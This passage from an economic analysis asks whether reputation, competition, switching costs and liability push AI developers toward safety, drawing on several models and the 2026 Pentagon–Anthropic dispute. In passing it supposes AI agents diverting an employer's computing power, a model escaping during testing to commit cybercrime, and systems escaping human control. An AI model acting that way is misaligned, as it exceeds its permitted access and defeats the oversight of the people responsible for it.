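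A newcomer to one market may instead bring a reputation from another. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) explains that a firm can have reason to be honest about a new product because dishonesty would put at risk its profits on an established product with the same brand, even if the new product alone would not give it enough reason. This makes it easier for a well-known software company to start selling claims assistants. It doesn't help a start-up with a single product, which is probably the kind of entrant most people worry about.

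Choi and Peitz suggest that such a start-up could build a reputation through a more established firm. In their main model, an unknown supplier sells its product as an input to a respected firm that has the expertise to check it. Customers know that the respected firm's product works only if its inputs do, so when that product performs well, they infer that the supplier is good too. In return for this endorsement, the supplier accepts a low price at first, possibly below its own cost. A small AI developer could likewise sell its model through an established insurance software firm, then use that record to approach insurers directly.

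This makes it easier for suppliers to enter the market but can keep out unproven firms that would sell their products. An unproven software firm might misuse a good model, and customers who saw the result could blame the model's developer. The developer will therefore want to charge the unproven firm more than a respected one, or may refuse to deal with it. Choi and Peitz show that a respected firm can keep its position this way even when its rival is more efficient and customers can easily judge the rival's own product.

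A large investment can also substitute for a track record. Grossman and Horn (1987), in *Infant-Industry Protection Reconsidered*, describe how such spending can reassure buyers if the firm needs years of sales to recover the money. A fly-by-night firm, which plans to sell bad work and disappear, would have only one period in which to earn it back. Honest firms may have to invest more than they otherwise would to make clear to buyers that they are not fly-by-night.

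The investment has to be one that the firm can't easily undo. A developer that builds its own data centre is tied to the market in a way that one renting computers by the hour is not. Anthropic could afford heavy losses while it overtook OpenAI, its older rival, among business customers. Its success shows that the door is open to newcomers with billions of dollars. (Grossman and Horn note that the signal can run the other way where sunk costs don't matter, as in many services, and that an honest firm might then prove itself by staying small at first.)

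### When obscurity is an advantage

In all of these models, being unknown is a handicap. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, reach the opposite result by assuming that a scandal is a greater risk to a well-known company. Regulators place stricter requirements on developers that train models with large amounts of computing power, and a company with many users is more likely to have its failures exposed. In the paper's model, an incumbent must therefore meet a stricter safety standard than an entrant to avoid damage to its reputation.

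The paper represents each company's AI model as a linear regression, a simple statistical method that has often predicted how larger models improve with more data. Each company receives training examples and decides what share to label with the most useful answers and what share with the safest. The two sometimes differ, as when a user asks for dangerous information. The incumbent has to label part of its data with the safest answers, so its model never fully matches the most useful answers, however much data it collects.

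An entrant under no safety constraint can label all its training data for usefulness. Its errors keep shrinking as it adds data and eventually fall below the incumbent's. If the incumbent's permanent shortfall is *G* and the entrant's error falls in proportion to *N*^(−ν), where *N* is its number of training examples, the entrant catches up once *N* is roughly *G*^(−1/ν), which is finite even if the incumbent has infinite data.

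Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν = 0.34 from earlier research on language models. At that value, halving the incumbent's shortfall means the entrant needs almost eight times as much data. The shortfall shrinks when safety and usefulness conflict less, or when the incumbent's safety standard is looser. Research that made AI safer without making it less useful would therefore make entry harder in this model.

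When the incumbent's data is finite, the entrant's advantage depends on how much the incumbent has.

- With a small dataset, the incumbent gains almost as much from extra data as the entrant does, and the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent.
- In a middle range, the entrant's requirement grows with the 0.75 power of the incumbent's dataset, so that doubling the incumbent's data raises it by about 68%.
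- Beyond that, extra data barely improves the incumbent's model, and the entrant's requirement stops growing.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also consider an entrant that must meet a safety standard. The entrant can still catch up with an incumbent that has unlimited data if the entrant's standard is looser, but it needs far more data as the gap between the two companies' shortfalls narrows. If the standards were the same, no finite amount of data would be enough.

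The entrant's advantage comes entirely from being allowed to be less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the outcome "a race to the bottom for safety", and point out that regulators who scrutinise only dominant companies would encourage competition but reduce safety. Their model stops when the entrant joins the market, so it doesn't cover what happens once the entrant is large enough to attract scrutiny itself.

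Some evidence supports the model's assumption that safety and usefulness conflict. Anthropic's misuse filters, for example, lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on Kelly and colleagues' test of harmless questions. The assumptions about customers are harder to accept for a business like an insurer. In the model, every user picks the system with the best overall performance, and no user is more skeptical of a newcomer's results. That could describe a programmer, who can run AI-written code and see at once whether it works, but an insurer might wait years to learn how a system copes with a flood, and may well question an unknown supplier more closely than a famous one.

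The two kinds of model could each be accurate for a different part of the same market, which would be bad for safety. Newcomers could easily compete on performance that customers can see, helped by looser safeguards, but would struggle to win business by taking care that customers can't see. The start-ups that entered the market successfully would tend to be those that had spent the least on preventing rare failures.

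### Why helping newcomers can backfire

If good newcomers can't get started, a government might protect them from competition until they have a record. Grossman and Horn examined this idea in a model of a country whose local firms are unknown to buyers and compete with trusted foreign suppliers. Local firms differ in how cheaply they can produce quality. The most efficient choose to build a reputation, while less efficient ones may enter to sell low-quality goods briefly and then leave. The government taxes imports for one period, which lets local firms charge more while buyers learn which of them are good.

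The tax fails because it raises every newcomer's price equally. If it adds a dollar to the price of a batch, careful and careless firms both get the dollar, and the careless firm still saves just as much by skimping on quality. The higher price also draws in firms that previously found entry unprofitable, which are worse than the average newcomer. Grossman and Horn find that temporary protection lowers the country's welfare whenever buyers have accurate expectations about the average quality of local firms.

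The result still holds when firms can prove their intentions through large investments. Protection makes it more tempting for a fly-by-night firm to imitate an honest one, so honest firms have to invest even more to stand out. The extra spending uses up the subsidy, and no additional firms enter.

They identify one case for temporary help, when buyers are far too pessimistic. If even the worst local firm in the market is better than buyers expect the average one to be, a small tax does some good by letting in honest firms that prejudice had kept out. Insurers that had seen a run of failed AI projects might be too pessimistic in this way, but a government would find it hard to tell.

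Protection for newcomers can work better if it comes in the second period. Fly-by-night firms have left by then, so the benefit reaches only firms that delivered good quality in the first period, and the prospect of it gives borderline firms a reason to be honest. This helps if the least profitable firms in the market are fly-by-nights and firms cannot signal their quality in advance. But newcomers have to believe the promise of protection when they enter, and the government has no reason to keep it once the second period arrives.

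Grossman and Horn extend their criticism of import taxes to output subsidies in general, so it would also apply to paying insurers to try claims assistants from start-ups. A subsidy at signing would go to careful and careless developers alike. A bonus at renewal, after the insurer had checked a year of claims, would favour careful developers more, but only for the kinds of failure that those claims can reveal.

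## The case that customers pay for the wrong kind of safety

Even if customers noticed every failure and gave careful newcomers a fair trial, they would still pay developers mainly to prevent the failures that cost them money. Critics of market-driven safety think this leaves out the most important risks, because an AI system may hurt people who never bought one.

### Who bears the harm

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or third parties, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and catastrophic, meaning losses above $100 million. A customer who suffers a minor harm after taking a chatbot's faulty advice has had a small product accident. A firm whose AI coding agent puts a bug in a core system and shuts it down has had a large one. Among third parties, a writer whose copyrighted text a model reproduces suffers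 a small harm, and the victims of a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes suffer a severe one. Trout concludes from economic theory that market forces do much more to prevent accidents to customers than accidents to anyone else. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and so has some interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill.)

Suppose an insurer's AI claims assistant handles a million claims a year and overpays one in a thousand by $2,000. The insurer loses $2 million a year and would pay up to that much for a fix.

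Now suppose the assistant underpays one claim in a thousand by the same amount, so the insurer's clients lose the money. A fifth of the underpaid clients notice and complain, and each complaint costs the insurer the missing $2,000 plus $3,000 in staff time and legal fees. The staff time and legal fees total $600,000, but the insurer keeps $1.6 million that it owed to the clients who never noticed. It comes out $1 million ahead, so it has no financial reason to want the error fixed. Lawsuits, regulators or lost renewals could change that, and most insurers would presumably rather not cheat people by accident. But the market protects a customer's clients only to the extent that they can notice the harm and make the customer pay for it.

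The insurer would pay almost nothing to prevent harm to outsiders. If a criminal uses the same developer's model to defraud pensioners in another country, the insurer's claims line works as well as before. The insurer might start to care if the story embarrassed it, or if the criminal moved on to fake insurance claims.

Some risks, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a system that escapes human control, would hurt nearly everybody, including the insurer. Suppose better safeguards at one developer would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. Those safeguards would be worth $1 billion a year to the world. An insurer that stood to lose $1 billion in the catastrophe would value them at $100,000 a year if its purchase alone determined whether the developer introduced them. If its purchase had a one-in-1,000 chance of changing the developer's decision, that value would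 fall to $100.

The problem is different when a rare failure would ruin the customer itself. A bank whose coding agent could bring down its payment system has strong reason to pay for prevention, but it has trouble telling which supplier has done the work. Better evidence would help the bank, though not the pensioners.

### The limits of a race to the top

Critics of the "race to the top" accept that competition fixes some problems. When a model visibly misbehaves, users complain, and developers often release a fix within days. But the critics object that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that every developer is safe enough. The chance of a catastrophe may depend mostly on the least careful developers, even though customers reward the most careful ones.

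If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%. If a race to the top leads nine of them to cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 1.9%. But more than half of the remaining risk comes from the one developer that didn't join in. Customers of the other nine already avoid the holdout and can do little more to reduce its risk, and it may attract buyers who find the others' safeguards annoying.

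Imitation can also be slow. Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. The critics therefore want legal minimum standards alongside competition, to bind the developers that customers' preferences don't influence.

### When one method serves both purposes

Defenders of the market reply that customers needn't care about catastrophes if the methods that prevent them also make better products. For example, if an AI agent diverts its employer's computing power to an unauthorised task, the employer wants this stopped because it pays for that power. The same tendency in a more capable system could be an early sign of something much worse, so a developer that learned to prevent it would please its customers and reduce a severe risk.

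How often this happens depends on the safeguard. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

Anthropic uses training to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably, which an insurer also wants. The reply works well here, at least for the danger that a model acts against its user's wishes, but less well for misuse, because a model that merely follows instructions more closely is also more useful to a fraudster.

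The second layer is safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. These can interfere with honest work, and some customers leave over refusals. But a developer can sometimes make an exception for a buyer it trusts. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its own partners to loosen the model's restrictions for the agency's work, which could be done without changing other users' safeguards. The court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

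The third layer, a usage policy, forbids certain uses by contract. An insurer with no plans to build autonomous weapons won't object to a ban on them, but it won't pay extra for one either.

Reliability work therefore overlaps a lot with safety work when a system departs from what its user wants, but little when the user is the danger. Some safety work has no everyday benefit for customers. For example, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't help an insurer predict how well the model will handle a claim for a dented bumper. Customers may pay for many of the methods that severe risks require, but someone else has to pay to find out whether those methods are good enough.

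### Why a provider may do too little even for its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that an AI provider may underinvest even in preventing harm that its customers bear. The paper models one provider that sells several competing firms access to its model. It covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophic risks. When accidents happen, the firms suffer lost reputation or penalties, while the provider faces no liability or damage to its own name. Its only reason to make the model safer is that the firms will then pay more for access.

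The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every customer.
2. Each customer negotiates its access fee with the provider.
3. Each customer decides how much extra safety training to do for its own use.
4. The customers compete with one another for sales.

The negotiation divides what a customer gains from using the model. With a subscription fee, the provider's share of that gain equals its bargaining power, φ, a number between 0 and 1. By the time the two sides negotiate, the provider has already spent its money on safety and can't get it back. If the safety training is worth an extra $1,000 to a customer and φ is 0.5, the fee rises by only $500, so the provider pays the whole cost of the training but collects half of the benefit.

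Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples it uses. If the provider trains on *n* examples and a customer adds *k* of its own, the customer's system is as safe as one trained on *k* + *n*^ρ of the customer's examples. The transfer exponent ρ, also between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general examples carry over to the customer's particular work. At ρ = 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples improve safety as much as 100 of the customer's.

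Each customer wants a total of *K* examples, because another would cost more than the accidents it would prevent. The customer buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied, so the provider's training saves each customer from buying *n*^ρ examples. Let there be *m* customers, and let an example cost a customer λ and the provider λₚ.

- The joint gain from the provider's training is *m*λ*n*^ρ − λₚ*n*, which is largest at *n* = (*m*ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)).
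- The provider's own gain is φ*m*λ*n*^ρ − λₚ*n*, which is largest at *n* = (φ*m*ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)).
- Dividing the second result by the first leaves φ^(1/(1−ρ)). If φ and ρ are both 0.5, this is 0.5², or 0.25.

So the provider invests about a quarter of what would be best for it and its customers together. Suppose 40 insurers each want the equivalent of 500 examples, and an example costs an insurer $10 and the provider $1.

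| | Best for all of them together | What the provider chooses |
|--|--|--|
| Provider's examples | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Their worth in each insurer's own examples | 200 | 100 |
| Examples each insurer adds | 300 | 400 |
| Total safety for each insurer | 500 | 500 |
| Combined cost | $160,000 | $170,000 |

The provider saves $30,000 by doing less, and the insurers spend an extra $40,000 to make up for it. The insurers would pay the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has decided how much to do, so they never make that deal. If the provider trained on 40,000 examples anyway, it would collect $40,000 in extra fees and make nothing on the work.

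Total safety is the same in both columns. As long as customers are also investing, they make up the provider's shortfall, so they do more of the work but nobody is less safe. In practice, a small firm might not have the skill to do the extra training, and then safety would probably suffer. In the model, the provider alone determines total safety only when it has so many customers, or such cheap training, that the customers have nothing left to add. It may then invest less or more than would maximize the industry's combined profits, depending on its bargaining power and how hard its customers compete.

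Charging by use, as API providers do, makes the shortfall worse. A per-use fee raises the cost of every sale, so a customer that pays it also loses business to its rivals. If the 40 insurers sold nearly identical policies, each extra dollar in fees would cost an insurer almost two dollars in profit. The provider therefore could not raise its fees as much for better safety, and would train on only about 2,600 examples.

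Competition between customers also encourages safety training. Tsoy finds that customers generally do more of it than would maximise their industry's profits, because an insurer whose assistant makes fewer mistakes takes business from other insurers. That may still not be enough, since the paper's main measure of welfare counts profits and what consumers gain from buying the product, but not the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

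The model's formula for *K* also shows what happens when part of the harm falls on other people. *K* is proportional to *b*^(1/(1+β)), where *b* is the cost of accidents to the customer and β measures how quickly training reduces them. Suppose β is one-third, close to the rate that Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt used. A customer that bears a sixteenth of the harm then wants an eighth as much safety training as one that bears all of it, but has only twice as many preventable accidents. If the customer bears none of the harm, it wants no training to prevent it, and the provider can't charge anyone for that training.

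These results would be more hopeful if the provider had a reputation to lose, as sellers do in Klein and Leffler's model. Protecting that reputation would give it a reason to invest, in addition to the fees it could negotiate.

### A reputation that the whole industry shares

An accident at one company can hurt the reputation of its whole industry. In 1979 a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the accident damaged the reputation of nuclear power in general. Trout expects an equivalent AI accident to do the same to the AI industry, and sees preventing it as a collective action problem.

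Suppose there are five developers of equal size, and a disaster caused by any of them would cost the industry $50 billion in lost sales. Each can spend $30 million a year on a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of disaster by one in 1,000. The precaution saves the industry $50 million a year on average. But a developer acting alone would get only a fifth of that saving, or $10 million, so it doesn't take the precaution. If all five took it, each would spend $30 million and gain $50 million. Any one of them could then drop out, save its $30 million, and still get $40 million worth of protection from the other four.

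In this example, a developer with more than 60% of the market would take the precaution without any help, because it would bear most of the loss. This counts against the hope that more competition will make AI safer. So do theoretical studies that Trout reviews, in which reputation does less to keep products safe as the number of competitors grows, whether firms share a reputation or have their own.

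The free-riding is less severe if customers can tell whose product failed and abandon only that developer. But a disaster big enough to turn people or governments against AI as a whole would hurt careful developers too. They therefore have a selfish reason to support rules that bind careless developers, or to fund safety research jointly.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A supplier can also lose one of its largest customers over a safety policy. In early 2026 the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic over two limits on how the military could use Claude.

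Anthropic had a strong track record with the department. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Outside the negotiations over restrictions, the company had heard only praise from its government customers about Claude's performance.

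That autumn the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its reasons were partly about reliability. It believed Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that in surveillance the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, which is a concern for the people under surveillance rather than the buyer. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that he had many other vendors who had never raised them.

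On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Days later the department formally designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries. Anthropic could bear the direct loss, since the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of the annualised revenue the company was on track for at the end of 2025. The ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the company gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

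Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The court found that Anthropic could not view, alter or shut down the models it had supplied, and that its two limits existed only as contract terms. But it said the department was free to choose its AI vendor. In January Hegseth had already ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use, so even a complete victory in court would not make the department buy from a supplier that insisted on such limits.

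The second case concerned a designation under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the department by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work. In May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and another judge had already suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label. If reliability means doing what the buyer expects, a supplier with firm principles is less reliable, however well its product has worked so far.

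On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The department was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

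The Defense Department is not a typical customer. An insurer that dislikes a supplier's usage policy can't order the government to boycott that supplier, and the California court thought the sanctions had more to do with anger at Anthropic's public criticism than with any fault in its product. The January instruction on contracts makes a restriction that protects outsiders a reason to reject a bid. It is better evidence about demand because it applies to every AI supplier.

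Other parts of the government were less willing to do without Anthropic. In April the company began offering its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using it that month. Anthropic could afford to refuse one very large buyer partly because other buyers badly wanted its product. A developer with a more ordinary product might have had to give up either the policy or the business.

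## Whether a trusted supplier keeps improving

A developer that insurers already trust can keep spending on careful work, or it can cut costs and rely on its reputation until the insurers notice. Those who think reputation rewards safety expect it to keep spending because it has more to lose than an unknown rival, while those who worry about protecting incumbents expect it to cut back because its customers are reluctant to leave. Economists have built models that support each view, and the models differ mainly in how customers respond after something goes wrong.

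### How a good record can weaken the incentive to work

The longer a supplier's good record, the more a failure looks like bad luck to its customers. Suppose a careful supplier gives an insurer a good quarter 95% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time, and the insurer starts out thinking its supplier is equally likely to be either. After ten good quarters, the insurer is 95% sure that the supplier is careful, and one bad quarter would lower this to 78%. After twenty good quarters, it is 99.8% sure, and a bad quarter would lower this only to 98.7%. In the running example, careful work is worth $12 a batch and careless work $7, so a bad quarter reduces what the insurer would pay per batch by 88 cents after ten good quarters, but by only 5 cents after twenty.

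*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) uses a similar argument, which Hörner credits to the economist Bengt Holmström, to show that a monopolist won't work hard forever. If customers expected it always to take care, they would eventually blame every failure on chance, and failures would hardly reduce its revenue. It would then do better by slacking, so customers would be wrong to expect care. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) discusses a related result in which reputations are temporary.

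Competition restores the incentive in Hörner's model because customers compare each supplier with its rivals. A loss of 5 cents barely affects a monopolist, but it is enough to send a customer to a rival that charges the same price and has an unbroken record. Customers in the basic model leave after a single bad outcome, so firms that are capable of good work always make the effort. But even careful firms are sometimes unlucky, and in every period some of them lose all their customers and go out of business.

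The argument also holds when customers of the same firm have different experiences, as they would if an AI model garbled one insurer's claims and handled another's perfectly. But it fails if switching suppliers costs anything. Hörner points out that, whatever the cost, customers eventually become so sure of a firm that one failure no longer persuades them to switch. Suppose switching costs the insurer the equivalent of 50 cents a batch, and it rates an available rival as highly as it rated its own supplier before the failure. The insurer would leave if a bad quarter followed twelve good ones, but stay if it followed thirteen. A supplier that understood this would therefore have a reason to take great care for only a little over three years.

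Customers also need to know enough about a supplier's rivals to see that the rivals are better. Hörner concludes that where buyers are poorly informed and quality is costly and hard to control, competition alone is unlikely to make a difference. Those conditions fit the case of rare AI failures fairly well.

### Suppliers with more to lose

A long record can also bring customers that a supplier does not want to lose. *Is Bigger Better?* (Fishman and Rob, 2005) models firms that spend money each period to improve their chance of making a good product. Some new buyers hear about a particular firm's record from an earlier buyer. They buy from that firm if its run of good products is long enough, and otherwise try a firm at random.

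Suppose every firm gets 100 customers a period from these random searches, and 80% of buyers pass on a recommendation. A firm that failed recently gets only those 100, because new buyers ignore recommendations for it. Once its run of success is long enough for recommendations to count, its customers grow to 180, then 244, rising towards a ceiling of 500. A single failure sends it back to 100. The firm therefore spends more on quality as its run gets longer, and can charge more because buyers expect better work.

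A study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu offers some support for Fishman and Rob. After a seller's first negative rating, its sales grew much more slowly and further negative ratings arrived about twice as fast. This fits a model in which a firm makes less effort once it has lost its good reputation. It would also fit sellers whose work was already getting worse, if the first negative rating was an early sign of the decline.

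The result depends on what buyers expect. The same model has another equilibrium in which buyers ignore track records, so no firm gains by building one and none spends anything on quality. More importantly for AI, each buyer in the model is in the market for only one period and has no existing ties to a supplier. An insurer that has spent two years connecting its claims system to a supplier would find it much harder to switch.

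A reputation can also outlast the people who earned it. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2000) models a market in which firms occasionally leave and newcomers compete to buy their names. Competent newcomers are most likely to buy an average name, hoping to build it into a good one. Incompetent newcomers profit more from buying an excellent name and running it down, or from buying a poor one. Customers may therefore need to watch the supplier with the best reputation closely, especially after a sale. In AI, a similar change can happen without a sale, when key researchers leave or a provider puts a new model behind a familiar name.

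Customers who worry about such changes may get better work. In a version of the model from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, a firm's type may be randomly redrawn in any period without customers knowing. Suppose the insurer's supplier has a 5% chance of being redrawn each quarter, and the new type is equally likely to be careful or careless. However good the record, the insurer then never starts a quarter more than 97.5% sure that the supplier is careful. A bad quarter after a long good run now takes at least 54 cents off the value of a batch, which is more than the 50 cents it costs to move. Because the insurer would leave, the supplier has a reason to keep trying, which it would lose if the insurer trusted it completely.

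### How far quality can slip before customers leave

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey the economics of markets in which customers find it difficult or expensive to change supplier. Suppliers compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars because they will have power over those customers later. Once customers are locked in, a supplier can raise its price or let its quality fall. A fall in quality leaves customers just as badly off as a price rise and may be harder to spot.

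Suppose an insurer's AI assistant makes 1,000 mistakes a year, each costing the insurer $2,000. Switching suppliers would cost $4 million in new software, retraining and disruption. At 10% interest, that is equivalent to paying $400,000 a year forever, the cost of 200 mistakes. If a rival charges the same price and its assistant also makes 1,000 mistakes a year, the current supplier can let its assistant's mistakes rise to 1,200 a year before the insurer would gain by switching.

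If the rival cuts its mistakes to 500, the incumbent has to get down to 700. The switching cost lets the incumbent lag by a fixed amount, but it still has to improve as its rivals do. This gives some support to the view that reputation rewards good work, provided that there are rivals and the insurer can count the mistakes.

The permitted lag is longer if the insurer expects to replace the new system soon, because it would have fewer years to recover the cost of switching. The table shows how many extra mistakes a year the insurer would tolerate.

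| Cost of moving | New system lasts for ever | Five years | Three years |
|--|--|--|--|
| $1 million | 50 | 132 | 201 |
| $4 million | 200 | 528 | 804 |
| $10 million | 500 | 1,319 | 2,011 |

AI models improve so quickly that an insurer might reasonably plan no more than three years ahead. Rapid progress usually hurts incumbents, but here it can protect one that has fallen behind, because customers doubt that a rival that is better today will still be better by the time they finish switching.

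An incumbent could use the same slack to take bigger risks. A one-percentage-point rise in the yearly chance of a $40 million disaster would also cost the insurer $400,000 a year on average. The insurer probably couldn't detect that change, so it might stay even if switching suppliers were free.

Lock-in gives a supplier more to lose from a serious failure. If it charges a locked-in insurer an extra $400,000 a year, it loses that income as well as its normal profit if the insurer leaves. It will therefore work hard to avoid failures that would convince the insurer to pay to switch. It has much less reason to fix the ordinary mistakes that the insurer will tolerate.

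Competition for new customers can return some of this money to them. A supplier that expects to collect an extra $400,000 a year for ever would give up as much as $4 million at signing to win the contract. *Coordination and Lock-In* concludes that such competition can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. But a discount at signing gives the supplier no reason to take care five years later. So the insurer may pay a fair price over the life of the contract and still get less reliability than it would have chosen.

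Incumbents often have reason to keep switching costs high. Farrell and Klemperer find that selling incompatible products is often more profitable, especially for dominant firms with many existing customers, and that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. They favour policies that encourage compatibility. In the example, a shared format for claims data might lower the cost of switching from $4 million to $1 million. The incumbent could then lag by only 50 mistakes, rather than 200, before the customer had reason to leave, and nobody would have to inspect the incumbent's work.

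### Launching before the tests are finished

Switching costs also affect how long developers spend testing, because customers who will be hard to win back are worth winning early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that can each launch an AI system now or test it for one period first. Launching an unsafe system causes an accident, and the developer then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. If only one developer launches early and its system proves safe, that developer keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives.

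This head start may have several causes. Early users supply data that improves the model, and a developer can use a better model to build the next one faster. Switching costs add to the advantage, particularly once AI agents have learned a customer's habits and preferences.

Suppose two developers share a market that would bring in $100 million in profit each period, each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and an accident costs $1 billion in liability. If one developer launches now, its expected profit for the period is $90 million and its expected liability is $100 million, for an expected loss of $10 million. If both launch, each takes half the market and bears half the usual liability, so each has an expected loss of $5 million. If a period of testing would reveal any danger, the two developers would jointly do best to wait.

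But each also considers the next period. Let *q* be the chance that both systems are safe and *k* the share of the market that an early launcher keeps. The head start is then worth *q*(*k* − ½) × $100 million. If the two systems' risks have a correlation of 0.5, *q* is 85.5%.

| Share kept by an early launcher | Value of the head start | What the developers do |
|--|--|--|
| 55% | $4.3 million | Both wait |
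| 60% | $8.6 million | Both wait or both launch |
| 70% | $17.1 million | Both launch |

At 70%, launching pays whatever the other developer does, because a head start is worth more than the $10 million loss. Both therefore launch, neither gets the head start, and each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had waited. At 60%, launching pays only if the other developer launches too. Each must guess what the other will do, and both may launch for fear of missing out, even though both would rather wait.

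Choi and colleagues find that a race becomes more likely as the two developers' systems become more alike. If one system is safe, the other probably is too. A developer that launches early can therefore expect a serious competitor to arrive, which makes a head start worth more.

Developers can also make the opposite error and wait too long to launch. When tests are imperfect, a developer can learn about its own system by watching what happens to a similar one. Suppose two developers' systems have identical risks, with a 15% chance that both are dangerous, tests catch 72% of unsafe systems, and an early launcher keeps 60% of the market. If one developer launched now, the two together would expect to make $20 million, compared with about $13 million if both waited. But the first to launch would expect to lose $14 million, while the other would expect to gain $34 million by learning from it,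 so neither is willing to go first.

That is too little entry for the developers, though perhaps not for anyone else. Choi and colleagues show that it is best for everyone if neither developer launches early, provided that an accident would do enough harm to society and the two periods matter about equally. They suggest making developers liable for more of the damage and reducing head starts, for example by supporting models that anyone can download and run. They think direct rules on risky launches may also be necessary, because these measures can't easily remove the fear of missing out.

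Their model covers launch timing and leaves investment in safety to future research. It also describes a market in which customers have yet to choose a supplier. If an incumbent's customers would stay with it whoever launched first, then by the same reasoning it would gain nothing by launching early, so it would wait for the tests. Switching costs may therefore be most dangerous while customers are choosing a supplier, and encourage some patience afterwards. In AI, though, customers keep finding new uses for the technology, and each new use can start another contest for their business.

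### Whether fewer developers would be safer

If developers neglect safety because they are racing each other, a market with fewer of them might be less dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes this argument about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm in the paper's model divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed.

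When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose by reaching AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well join in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms, because they spend enough of the extra money on safety, but more likely when the number of firms is above the critical number.

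Probably the best argument for tolerating entrenched incumbents is that if insurers' demand for a track record keeps some developers out, those that remain may feel less pressure to hurry and have more to spend on safety. But the requirement excludes firms that can't find cautious business customers, and those may not be the firms racing to build very powerful models. A developer with rich enough backers can train such a model without selling anything to an insurer.

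An earlier paper by one of the three economists, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), reaches a different conclusion. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its system. A looser system competes better, but the loosest one on the market sets the risk of catastrophe for everybody. A developer that is stricter than its rivals gives up sales without making anyone safer, so they all end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the developer keenest to win.

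Let *N* be the number of developers, π the value of winning to the keenest developer divided by what it would lose in a catastrophe, and α a measure of how much a stronger system improves the odds of winning. Rearranging Polborn's equilibrium condition gives the pressure to loosen restrictions as απ(*N* − 1)/(*N*(*N* + π)). This is zero for a single developer. With α = 1 and π = 0.5, it is 0.100 for two developers and falls to 0.095 for three, 0.073 for five and 0.043 for ten.

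Two rivals are therefore the worst case, as long as the developer keenest to win values winning less than avoiding catastrophe. If π is above 1, three rivals are worse than two. In this example, if demand for track records reduced the number of trusted developers from five to two, the remaining developers would be more reckless. If it left only one, that developer would be safer.

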